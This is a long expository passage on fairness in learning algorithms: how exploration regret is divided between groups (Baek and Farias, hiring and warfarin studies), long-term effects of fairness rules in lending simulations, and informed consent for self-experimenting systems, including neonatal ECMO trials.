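A clinic can end up with a policy that serves every group well, even if most of the losses during learning fell on one group. One can measure how those losses were divided by adding up each group's regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, prove that a system with the lowest possible total regret can place all of that regret on one group. In their basic model, the group whose best option is worse than every other group's best option gains nothing from sharing data with the others.

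### Two groups and a shared drug

Suppose a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients. Both groups can take a shared drug, which improves a health score by 0.3 points on average. Group A can also take a drug that improves it by 0.4 points, and group B a different one that improves it by 0.7. The shared drug is the worse choice for both groups, but the hospital has to try it to find that out. Results have a variance of 1 between patients, so the hospital learns very little from a single result.

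Baek and Farias build on a classic limit on how fast anyone can learn. A method that learns reliably, whatever the true averages are, must in the long run give an inferior option to at least about

(2 / gap²) × ln T

patients. The gap is the difference between this option and the group's best one, T is the total number of patients, and ln T is its natural logarithm, which is about 14 for a million patients.

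If the hospital learned about group A separately, the gap would be 0.1, so it would have to give the shared drug to 200 ln T patients. Each would lose 0.1 points, for a total of 20 ln T. For group B the gap is 0.4, so 12.5 ln T patients would each lose 0.4 points, for a total of 5 ln T.

If the hospital pools its data, 200 ln T trials are enough for both groups. Each trial results in a loss of 0.1 points if run on group A and 0.4 if run on group B, so the hospital minimizes the total loss by running them all on group A. Group A then loses 20 ln T points, the same as it would without pooling, and group B loses nothing.

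An upper-confidence-bound method can produce this outcome without anyone programming it to. It gives group A the shared drug whenever the drug's optimistic score rises above 0.4, but gives it to group B only if the score rises above 0.7. Every trial on group A lowers the score again, so it almost never reaches 0.7. Baek and Farias simulated a similar case with 3,000 decisions, and group B's losses practically stopped growing after about 200.

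Group A is no worse off than it would have been alone, so it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged it. Its complaint is that group B gets all of the 5 ln T that pooling saves. That seems reasonable if the two groups are partners in a joint project, especially as group A also has the worse treatment.

### Sharing the savings

Baek and Farias propose dividing the savings by the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' gains, here measured against what each group would lose alone. Let q be the share of the trials that the hospital runs on group B. Then

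group A's gain = 20 − 20(1 − q) = 20q

group B's gain = 5 − 80q

both multiplied by ln T. The 80 comes from 200 trials at 0.4 points each. The product, 20q × (5 − 80q), is largest when q is 1/32, so group B takes about 3% of the trials.

| Loss, in multiples of ln T | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning separately | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Lowest total | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nash solution | 19.4 | 2.5 | 21.9 |

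The total loss is about 9% higher than under the plan with the lowest total. Group B gives up half of its saving, while group A's loss falls by only 3%, because each unit of loss removed from group A adds four units to group B. Group A still bears almost 90% of the total. But equalizing the losses would make the total higher than if the groups didn't cooperate at all. The hospital would have to run a fifth of the trials on group B, and each group would lose 16 ln T, which is more than three times what group B would lose alone.

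A real hospital doesn't know the averages, so Baek and Farias developed an algorithm that keeps estimating each group's proper share of the trials. If a patient's group has had less than its share of the trials of an uncertain option, the patient gets that option. Otherwise, the patient gets the option that looks best. Baek and Farias prove that this reaches the Nash solution in the long run. In the simulation with 3,000 decisions, their algorithm's total regret was 4.7% higher than the ordinary method's.

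Their *price of fairness* is the fraction of the savings from pooling that the Nash solution gives up. In the hospital example, the savings fall from 5 ln T to about 3.1 ln T, a price of 37.5%. Baek and Farias prove that the price never exceeds 50% if every option is open either to all groups or to only one, as it is here. More generally, for G groups,

price of fairness ≤ 1 − r × (2√G − 1) / G

Each group has a maximum it could gain without leaving another group worse off than it would be alone, and r is the smallest of these maximums divided by the largest. The guarantee is weak when there are many groups. With 100 groups, it allows a price of 81% even when r is at its highest value, 1. In randomly generated problems with 50 groups, the median price was 1.5%, but it was 52% in problems with a deliberately lopsided structure.

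### Finding the right dose of warfarin

Baek and Farias also applied their method to data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients for whom doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. They sorted the doses into low, medium and high, and fitted a model that predicts the right category from facts such as age, weight and two genes. They divided the patients by race, into groups labelled A, B and C, and separately by age. They calculated how much each group would lose in the long run while a system learned which category was right for each patient.

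| Loss, in multiples of ln T | Race A | Race B | Race C | Under 70 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning separately | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 164.7 | 78.0 |
| Lowest total | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 151.6 | 23.2 |
| Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 149.3 | 29.3 |

With the lowest total, group C bears 90% of the loss. Pooling reduces its loss by only a tenth, whereas groups A and B avoid more than nine-tenths of theirs. The Nash solution more than triples group C's saving and raises the total loss by just 1%. For the age groups the change is smaller, and the total rises by about 2%. (The paper's text names group B and the older patients as the ones who benefit from the Nash solution, but its table shows that they pay for it.)

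The Nash solution also relieves group A of exploration altogether, so a "fair" division in this sense doesn't require everyone to contribute.

No patient received a dose from this system. The calculation assumes that the fitted model is exactly right, and it describes the very long run. It also counts every wrong dose category as equally bad, so it doesn't show which group would get the overdoses. A hospital would want to know this, because too much warfarin can cause serious bleeding and too little can allow a clot.

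### Learning from other people's trials

Free riding can also happen between organisations. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) studies a decision-maker who watches another one learn. Suppose two clinics choose between the same reminders for similar patients. If the first clinic learns by itself, its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions. The second can copy what the first has learned, and its regret stays below a fixed amount however long it operates.

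The second clinic can free ride just by seeing how often the first clinic uses each reminder, because a good learner ends up using the best one most of the time. It doesn't need to see whether the first clinic's patients turned up. Free riding is harder when patients differ. Jung and colleagues prove that the free rider must then know both the relevant facts about the other clinic's patients and their results. Medical confidentiality may therefore protect a hospital that explores from free riding by hospitals that don't, but it also slows learning for patients everywhere. Learning stops altogether if every hospital waits for another to explore first.

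Similarly, within one clinic, later patients benefit from trials on earlier ones. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one.

They also show that a group can be worse off just because another group uses the same system. In their example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can only reach the top bridge. Most of the minority can only reach the bottom bridge, but one in twenty can use either. The service soon has plenty of data on the top bridge, so when a minority driver can use either, an upper-confidence-bound method picks the bottom one to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, these drivers lose time. Without the majority, the service would have had less data on the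 top bridge and would have sent these drivers over it.

The minority's total loss grows with √T when the majority is present but stays below a constant when the majority is absent. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps the minority instead. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, because the cases are too hard to tell apart.

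The harm in this example is tiny, however. In the proof, the gap between the bridges is 1/√T, so it shrinks as the number of drivers, T, grows. With a million drivers, 2,500 have a choice and the gap is 0.001, so sending all of them the wrong way would mean two or three fewer good trips in total. Baek and Farias reply that if the gap stays fixed and the service runs long enough, the majority's presence can only help. The example refutes the idea that more data always leads to better decisions for everyone, but it isn't evidence of a large problem in practice.

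Raghavan and colleagues also describe conditions under which the system can learn without deliberately giving anyone an option that looks worse. If people's circumstances vary enough, different options will look best for different people, so the system will collect data on every option. A greedy method, which always picks the option that looks best, then does nearly as well as any other, and the harm from the majority's presence almost disappears. But the proof requires some random variation in every recorded fact and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those facts.

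### People nobody learns about

In lending and hiring, the greedy method can do the most harm to people it never selects. Suppose a bank lends only to groups whose repayment rate so far is at least 60%, and two groups both have a true rate of 70%. The bank has made 100 past loans to the first group and five to the second. The first group's record has about a 1% chance of being below 60% through bad luck, while the second group's has a 16% chance. If the second group's record is below 60%, the bank stops lending to that group permanently.

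The best evidence that exploration can help such people comes from *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), the study of 88,666 job applications mentioned earlier. The applications, from 2016 to 2019, were for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

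Li and colleagues compared two algorithms, both of which began with a model trained on interviews from 2016 and 2017. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance that the company would hire them if it interviewed them. The other added a bonus for being unusual:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √( (x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄) )

Here x is the list of facts about the applicant, x̄ is the average applicant, and V measures how much these facts vary in the training data. The bonus is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the data. Both algorithms then chose among the 39,947 applicants from 2018 and 2019 and updated their models after every 100 applicants.

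| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 57% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 40% | about 57% | 32% |
| Prediction plus bonus | 24.3% | 33% | 43% | 27% |

The company made about five fewer hires per 100 interviews with exploration than with prediction alone, although the difference had practically disappeared by the end of the period. Some applicants also lost interviews, because the total number was fixed. Asian applicants' share of interviews fell by 14 percentage points, while white applicants' share hardly changed.

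Which groups lost out depended on the data the algorithm used. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender, the Asian share of selected applicants rose to 63% and the white share fell to 23%. Asian applicants had received small exploration bonuses because most applicants were Asian, and without that information their education and work experience looked more distinctive. The Black and Hispanic share was 14%, still higher than among the applicants recruiters selected.

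The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates based on importance weights, so they are reliable only if recruiters had no useful information that the data lack. Li and colleagues could partly check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters more or less at random. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't spotting talent that the data didn't show.

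The diversity figure may be too high for a different reason. The algorithm could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from only those five. Its uncertainty about theatre graduates, and therefore their exploration bonus, shrank more slowly than it would have in real use.

The bonus gives people a chance to prove themselves but doesn't guarantee them a share of the interviews. When Li and colleagues raised the success rate of Black applicants in a simulation, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the one that only predicted. When they lowered a minority group's success rate, the exploring algorithm soon selected fewer of its members. In the real data, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants it selected showed no downward trend over 16 months, so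 the algorithm apparently wasn't learning that they were worse candidates. "Worse" here means less likely to be hired by this company, whose interviewers may also have been biased.

### Should uncertainty count against someone?

A cautious lender may prefer an applicant with a predicted repayment rate of 62%, give or take 3 points, to one with 57%, give or take 8. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that people from groups with a history of exclusion shouldn't suffer because the lender knows little about them. They consider a rule of lending whenever the top of an applicant's range is above a threshold. If the threshold is 60%, both applicants get a loan.

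They tested several methods on simulated loans over ten quarters. Three made some exploratory loans to applicants in an uncertain middle range, chosen at random, by predicted repayment, or by whether the margin of error crossed the threshold. Another made no exploratory loans but tried to account for the profits and losses the bank would have made on the loans it refused. When the simulated data understated how well the minority repaid, this last method reduced the gap between groups considerably, with little or no loss of profit. The exploration methods performed about the same as a lender that did not explore.

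That is weak support for exploration as a remedy, at least in the small amounts the simulation allowed. It is also hard to tell why the other method worked. The paper's definition of profit counts refusing someone who would have repaid as a loss to the bank, but the formula it gives for training counts it as a gain. Lee and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations rather than tests of methods ready for use.

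### When exploration is a burden and when it is a benefit

The same upper-confidence-bound method burdens group A in the drug example but helps Black and Hispanic applicants in the hiring study, because the two groups would get different things without exploration. Patients would get the dose that looks best for them, so exploration makes them worse off on average. Applicants who get an exploratory interview would otherwise be rejected. The interview takes an afternoon of their time, and most of the risk falls on the company and on whoever would have had the place.

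An exploratory loan helps a borrower who repays and could not have borrowed elsewhere, but it may leave one who defaults with debts and a damaged credit record. Greece's border system used some of its COVID tests on travellers from groups with little recent data. The test was a small nuisance for most of these travellers, and the benefit went to the people they might have infected.

It also matters whether the person can later benefit from what the system learns. Someone who takes warfarin for ten years may gain from a few weeks of careful trial and error with their own dose. A patient with sepsis gets one course of treatment, and what doctors learn from it mainly helps others.

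A group can suffer from being left out of exploration, even when exploration burdens each participant. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* that ethical guidelines call for an equitable distribution of both the burdens and the benefits of research. Women have more adverse reactions to drugs than men, yet few trials examine differences between the sexes. Researchers have usually kept pregnant women out of vaccine trials because of possible harm to the fetus. This spares individual women a risk, but it has also left pregnant women and their babies without protection against dangerous infections.

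## Do fairness rules help people in the long run?

A fairness rule can get a group more loans and still leave it worse off, because each loan also affects the borrower's future access to credit. Someone who repays can borrow more easily next time, while someone who defaults may struggle to borrow for years. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), most work on fair algorithms ignores such effects and measures fairness at a single moment. Researchers who do study them have mostly used models of lending.

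### How more loans can hurt

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

A loan benefits a borrower on average only if p, the chance of repaying it, is above two-thirds (about 67%). If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank makes money only on people whose p is above 80%. It therefore refuses people between 67% and 80%, who would benefit on average. A fairness rule that gets these people loans helps their group, but a rule that makes the bank lend to many people below 67% can hurt it.

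For example, suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of repaying | 480 | 40 |
| 50% chance of repaying | 320 | 160 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority. The minority's average score rises by 10.5 points. If the bank has to approve the same share of both groups, it makes the most money by approving 60% of each, because approving fewer would turn away too many good majority customers. The 80 extra minority borrowers each lose 37.5 points on average, so the minority's average score falls by 4.5 points.

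An equal opportunity rule, which compares only people who would repay, would not help the minority in this example. To make the most money under that rule, the bank would keep the minority's loans at 40 and cut the majority's from 480 to about 200.

Liu and colleagues also applied their assumptions to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black people. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates did not lower the average, probably because the bank lent to far fewer people even without the rule. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case, but Liu and colleagues found other situations where it can do harm and equal approval rates would help.

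In their model, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, as long as a default is worse for the bank than for the borrower, relative to what each gains from repayment. This result assumes that the bank knows everyone's chance of repaying. If the bank underestimates that chance for a disadvantaged group, it lends to too few people in the group, and a fairness rule is more likely to help them.

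Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative to requiring equal rates of any kind. The bank decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then chooses the loans that most raise the disadvantaged group's average score. This only works if the bank can predict how a loan will affect the borrower.

### Repeating the decision

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar bank over many rounds, letting borrowers reapply with their new scores. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while maximising profit did not. A one-step analysis could easily have missed this harm, since equal opportunity did not lower Black people's average score in Liu and colleagues' calculations.

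*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) also reports that in these simulations, a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still violate it overall. Suppose that in a cautious year, a bank approves 50% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in a generous year it approves 90%. One group has 100 such applicants in each year. The other has 100 in the cautious year but only 20 in the generous one. Over the two years, the bank approves 70% of the applicants who would repay in the first group and 57% in the second.

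### Planning for a fairer future

Designers can try to avoid such surprises by making later effects part of what the system optimises. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) describes lending as a Markov decision process. The state is the applicant's race and financial profile, the action is to approve or refuse the loan, and the reward is the bank's profit. Each loan changes the population that later applicants come from.

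Hu and colleagues distinguish short-term fairness, such as equal approval rates today, from long-term fairness, which they define as both groups ending up with the same distribution of qualifications. A bank could set a lower threshold for one group and keep approval rates equal for decades without narrowing the gap in credit scores.

Designers can make the long-term goal a constraint, like the limits on harm described earlier. For example, they can require the gap between the groups' average credit scores to stay below a chosen size at every step. They can also add a penalty to the reward that grows with the gap. Either way, the system may make a loan that loses money today because it predicts that the loan will narrow the gap later.

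To do this, the system needs information about how people respond to its decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) lists a method by Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021) among those that assume a model of these responses is already available. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) instead use reinforcement learning for cases where nobody knows the responses in advance, so the system has to learn them by exploring.

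### When the bank sees only its own borrowers

Partial feedback can make an unfair lending policy look perfectly fair. If a bank checks equal opportunity using only people it has seen repay, everyone it counts got a loan, so the approval rate is 100% in both groups regardless of its policy.

Valdrighi and colleagues therefore developed SELLF, which trains a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. SELLF penalizes the lending system if the estimated gap between groups is too large, or if the people it refuses become so different from those it accepts that the predictions are unreliable. The second penalty makes the system lend to riskier applicants, which is a form of exploration.

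In the simulated bank used to test SELLF, credit scores ran from 1 to 10, rising by one after a repayment and falling by one after a default. The target was for approval rates among people who would repay to differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points. The gap was 3 points with SELLF, 38 points with a system that only maximised profit, and 30 to 41 points with three systems designed to enforce fairness using only observed repayments.

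This fairness reduced profits. Every system started with a balance of 1,000, and the average balance over the run was about 1,625 for the profit-maximising system and 1,246 for SELLF, so SELLF gained about 60% less by that measure. In a simulation of school admissions, where the system had less influence on people's qualifications, SELLF only reduced the gap from 15 points to 12, and no system met the target.

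### Is the cost temporary?

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, argue that a patient decision-maker can avoid much of the cost of fairness. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that a decision-maker might have to give up to keep the gap between two groups' average scores below a chosen limit. For a single round of decisions, this price approaches 100% as the limit approaches zero, even if the two groups are almost identical at the start, but over many rounds it can be close to zero.

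The policy that achieves this lends to everyone whose score should rise on average, even if the bank expects to lose money on them at first. In Liu and colleagues' example, a loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying loses the bank, on average, a quarter of what a repaid loan earns, but raises the borrower's score by about 19 points. If several such loans lift the borrower's chance of repaying above 80%, the bank can expect to profit from later loans. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than one that maximised immediate profit.

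The proofs need strong assumptions, including that scores have a maximum, so the groups become more alike as people reach it. One version also assumes that people with the maximum score always repay, and that everyone the policy invests in already has a very small chance of defaulting. The policy never lends to people whose scores are expected to fall, and the guarantee allows for any gap that remains because of them. In the earlier example, the policy would exclude 160 of the 200 minority applicants.

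Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, also find that a bank can earn back what fairness costs it, in this case after a single round of responses. Lending to someone just below the bank's threshold costs it very little at first. If the person repays, the bank gains a better customer, and if not, it can refuse the next application.

They tested this on the 2003 credit scores, assuming that a default costs the bank five times what a repaid loan earns. Each policy gave a weight between 0 and 1 to fairness, defined as a low refusal rate for the worse-off group, and the rest to limiting the bank's losses. When repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's credit score, for every fairness weight below about 0.19 there was a fairer policy that did at least as well on both goals and better on one. At that weight, the score Black applicants needed fell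 from about 655 to 580, while the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. When repayment added only 37.5 points, the cutoff weight was 0.09, and the threshold for Black applicants fell to about 620.

The bank no longer benefited when fairness was defined as equal refusal rates. Under that definition, the policy also raised the threshold for white applicants, and the bank did best by ignoring fairness.

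A bank can also appear to benefit because its customers are worse off. In another test by Valdrighi and colleagues, defaults lowered scores and nothing raised them. As the bank gave more weight to fairness, Black applicants became less likely to repay, yet its decisions became more accurate. People who might have repaid before were now unlikely to, so refusing them loans counted as correct.

### Applicants who give up

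In most of these models, everyone keeps applying. Palit and colleagues built a simulator, Eutopia, in which people apply for loans more often if their group is wealthier or has recently had more loans approved. Its 12,000 men and 12,000 women have characteristics based on American census data, and the men start out wealthier. Palit and colleagues compared lenders that penalised a gap in approval rates among creditworthy applicants with lenders that penalised a gap in wealth.

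| What the lender aimed for | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 46.5 | 4.9 |

Equal opportunity hardly reduced the wealth gap because it doesn't account for how often people apply. When approval rates are equal, someone who applies four times as often gets four times as many loans on average. In the simulation, the lender soon equalised approval rates, the penalty stopped having any effect, and men ended up with four times as many loans per person. Women gradually stopped applying. The share of women who got a loan in a given period peaked at about 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, even though the approval rates looked fair.

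*Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, also simulates applicants who drop out. Its applicants do so after repeated unjust refusals and after seeing what happens to their peers.

These results come from a learning method that accounts for how the lender's policy changes who applies. With an ordinary method, the profit-only lender earned 1.1 million and ended up approving nearly everyone. Palit and colleagues take the difference as evidence that accounting for people's responses matters, but this lender was meant to maximise profit and missed 85% of what was available, so it may simply have learned badly.

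The better method also had trouble with some goals. When the lender tried to raise the average wealth of the poorer group, women's wealth grew about ten times as much as men's, and the final gap was 3,082. A lender pursuing that goal should have switched to helping men once women overtook them, so this looks more like a failure of learning than a problem with the goal.

Eutopia's results also differ from those of the earlier simulations by D'Amour and colleagues. Lenders that only maximised profit did about as much harm in Eutopia as lenders that followed equal opportunity, but profit-maximising lenders did not harm the disadvantaged group in the earlier simulations.

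### Everything depends on the borrower

Such disagreements are hard to resolve because nearly all these results depend on an assumed model of how people respond to a decision. Liu and colleagues assumed the 75 and 150 points in their model rather than estimating them. The 2003 data show how often people with a given score repaid their debts, but not how a loan changed their scores.

The conclusion can reverse if a refusal is assumed to lower an applicant's score. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the score unchanged, whereas the test in which the gains from fairness covered its cost assumed a drop of 50 points. With that drop, a loan is better for the applicant than a refusal whenever the chance of repaying is above 44%, instead of 67%. If the bank in the earlier example made the same loans, the minority's average score would fall by 29.5 points without a fairness rule and by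 24.5 points with equal approval rates, so the rule would help the minority instead of hurting it.

Fifty points is probably too much for a refusal. Liu and colleagues say a refusal has a small effect on a real credit score compared with a default. But a refusal can harm people in other ways, for example if they can't repair the car they need for work.

Eutopia makes the opposite simplification by leaving a borrower's wealth unchanged after a default. A loan can therefore never make a borrower poorer, which rules out the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues warned about. A lender aiming for equal wealth predictably does well under these conditions, but it might do much worse if defaults ruined borrowers.

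Several models also assume that when someone's score rises, that person becomes more likely to repay. This makes sense if a loan pays for training that leads to a better job. But repaying a loan may only show that the borrower was already reliable. In that case, the bank has learned something useful about the borrower, but the loan has not made them more likely to repay.

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang et al., 2020) presents a model in which the same fairness rules can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on what causes people's qualifications to change.

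### What would real evidence look like?

To replace these assumptions with estimates, researchers would need to track the same people's income, savings, debts and credit scores for years. They would have to include people the lender refused and people who stopped applying. They would also need data from periods or places with different lending policies. Ordinary credit datasets, as Palit and colleagues point out, are snapshots taken under one policy, so they can't show how people would respond to another.

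Palit and colleagues consider live experiments hard to defend, because lenders would have to use policies that researchers expect to do harm. A less drastic option would be to draw lots among applicants very close to the threshold, where the lender has little reason to prefer one to another, and, several years later, compare those who got loans with those who didn't. This would show how a loan affects people near the threshold, but not how it affects people far below it or how a neighbourhood changes when everyone in it can borrow more easily. Drawing lots is also much harder to justify for some other decisions, such as whether to release someone on bail.

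Even with perfect data, researchers would still have to decide which long-run outcome is best. Liu and colleagues look at a group's average score, Hu and colleagues want groups to have equal distributions of qualifications, and Palit and colleagues mainly compare wealth. A group's average score can rise while some of its borrowers go bankrupt, and a wealth gap can close because the better-off group got poorer.

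So far, researchers have made these choices, which can determine the result. SELLF's developers also tested it on simulated bail decisions. The penalty for releasing someone who reoffended was nine times the reward for releasing someone who did not, and there was no penalty for keeping people in jail. No system finished above its starting balance of 1,000, and the highest average balance was exactly 1,000, apparently because that system released nobody. If the designers had penalized each day in jail, a different policy might have scored highest.

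In real lending, the lender would probably choose how to measure a loan's effect on the borrower, unless someone else insisted on choosing. Lenders have reason to prefer credit scores, which they already collect and which predict their losses. But if someone borrows money to repair a car, keeps a job because of it and later defaults, their credit score would fall and the loan would count as harmful. The borrower might disagree, but none of these simulations used evidence of what borrowers would want.

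## Have the people affected agreed to it?

The patients and volunteers in the health trials described earlier knew they had joined a study. YouTube's users had at most accepted the terms of service. In research, that would not normally count as *informed consent*, the permission people give once they know what researchers plan to do to them and what the risks are. Dinklo, Schermer and colleagues (2025), in *Creating a Basic Ethical Framework for Digital Lifestyle Interventions*, explain that the decision must be voluntary and free from manipulation, and that people must understand the information they receive about what they are agreeing to. Participants can normally also change their minds and leave.

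Researchers disagree about whether the consent requirement has exceptions. According to *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), American research rules allow some when the risk is extremely low and consent is hard to obtain. In a survey of people who study online collaboration, 22% thought consent was always necessary.

### Agreeing to something that changes

Suppose the clinic tells a patient in January that it sends two reminders with equal probability. By March its system may be sending one of them to 95% of patients, which is not what the patient agreed to. The clinic can solve this by asking for consent to the rule ("we send each reminder more often the better it seems to work") and showing patients both reminders beforehand. This is possible in a trial like Oralytics, where the researchers had prepared every prompt, but much harder if the system chooses among millions of videos or writes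 its own messages.

Leaving is also more complicated than in an ordinary trial. The clinic can stop the reminders and delete the patient's results, but the system may have used those results to help choose reminders it has already sent to other patients.

A learning system may never separate research from ordinary service, which is the most basic obstacle to getting consent. A patient invited to join a drug trial can refuse and still get the usual treatment. But when a video service recommends a video partly to learn how users respond to it, the test is part of the service, so a user who objects may have to stop using it altogether.

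### Systems that experiment by themselves

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) used the term *autonomous experimentation* for experiments that a system itself runs on its users. They applied three principles from medical research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (keeping users' risk low) and justice (distributing the risk fairly). Companies had long experimented on their users, but Bird and colleagues argued that autonomous experimentation carried risks of its own and had received too little attention. They were especially concerned about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care.

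Raghavan and colleagues study this concern using the example of driving directions. To find out how fast a road is, a navigation service has to send somebody down it. Many drivers might agree to help on a Sunday afternoon but not on the way to hospital, and the service usually can't tell which kind of trip a driver is making.

Bird and colleagues also warn that some common safeguards don't work well for these systems. Ethics review might be one of them, because a review board normally approves a plan that states who will get which treatment and for how long. The designers of a bandit can show the board the possible actions and the rule for choosing among them, but they can't say in advance who will get which action, because that depends on results nobody has yet.

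Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023), in *Taking the Person Seriously*, go further, arguing that people can't consent to some of what these systems do. Recommenders learn mostly from clicks, scrolling and watch time, which people often produce without much thought. The system then reinforces whatever behaviour earns it reward, which can form habits over time. Greene and colleagues argue that people can't meaningfully consent to a habit they don't notice forming. They add that researchers and therapists who try to change behaviour need participants' consent and usually an ethics board's approval, while platforms can run autonomous experiments without any independent board.

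They also point out that among millions of users, some will get a long run of poor choices by chance. If a system picks at random 10% of the time, the chance that a user's next five recommendations are all random is one in 100,000. With a million users, that is about ten people at any moment.

Greene and colleagues' argument about habits is convincing when people don't know that a system is trying to change them, but less so when people want the change. Someone who installs HeartSteps to become more active has agreed to the aim, even if they never notice which prompts had an effect. Greene and colleagues also rely in places on psychological effects that other researchers have had trouble reproducing, such as "ego depletion", the idea that willpower runs out with use.

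### When asking makes little sense

Asking for individual consent would be almost absurd for one of Meta's learning systems, because the people it is meant to stop could refuse. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a contextual bandit that responds to Instagram and Facebook accounts suspected of automatically collecting other people's data. Its options include doing nothing, setting a puzzle, sending a code by text message and disabling the account. In live tests, it reduced this kind of data collection by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, compared with fixed rules.

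But some of the suspects were innocent. Wilson and colleagues included only accounts that Meta's software had flagged with high confidence, and these flags were right more than 90% of the time. One of the tests covered about 2.6 million accounts, so up to a quarter of a million may have belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. An identity check that asked for photos of the owner's face also had a bug that left some people unable to complete it. The system stopped using the check two days after the bug was noticed.

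The reviewers who approved the research decided that users had enough transparency because they had accepted the terms of service. That seems a weak basis for locking someone out of their account. A quick way to appeal would probably help people who are locked out more than a consent form would.

### Newborns on heart-lung machines

Doctors faced a much harder version of the problem in the 1980s, with newborn babies whose lungs were failing. A machine could take over the work of the heart and lungs, and early results were so good that doctors at the University of Michigan did not want to give half the babies in a trial the conventional treatment. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, therefore used a rule known as "randomised play-the-winner", which works like drawing balls from an urn:

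1. Start with one ball for each treatment.
2. For each baby, draw a ball to decide the treatment, then put it back.
3. If the baby survives, add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, add a ball for the other one.

The first baby got the machine and survived, which made the odds two to one in favour of the machine. The second baby got conventional treatment and died, which made them three to one. The next ten babies all got the machine and survived.

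This was good for the babies in the trial, but it left only one baby for comparison. If one of the 12 babies was going to die whatever the treatment, there was still a one in 12 chance that it would be the baby without the machine. Many doctors were not convinced, and other trials followed.

In Boston, O'Rourke, Crone and colleagues (1989) divided babies evenly until four had died in one group, then gave everyone the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, compared with none of the nine on the machine. Of the next 20 babies, who all got the machine, 19 survived. A British trial published in 1996 kept an even split throughout, and 54 of the 92 babies assigned to conventional treatment died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to the machine. Shifting patients quickly had protected babies in the Michigan trial, but it produced so little evidence that later trials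 put more babies into comparison groups.

The Boston doctors asked for consent only if a baby had been assigned to the machine. The parents of the ten babies on conventional treatment did not know that their child was in a trial. One can argue that these babies got the treatment they would have had anyway, and that telling their parents about a promising alternative they couldn't have would have been cruel. But the parents whose babies were worse off also had no chance to object.

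Fully informing parents would have been awkward in the Michigan trial too. After the second baby, an honest doctor would have had to tell parents that one baby had lived with the machine, one had died without it, and the next had a 25% chance of not getting it. Many parents would surely have refused to take part. Ordinary trials avoid this conversation by keeping interim results secret from participants and their doctors. In a trial that shifts towards the treatment that is doing better, anyone who knows the current odds also knows which treatment is ahead.

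### Facebook's emotional contagion study

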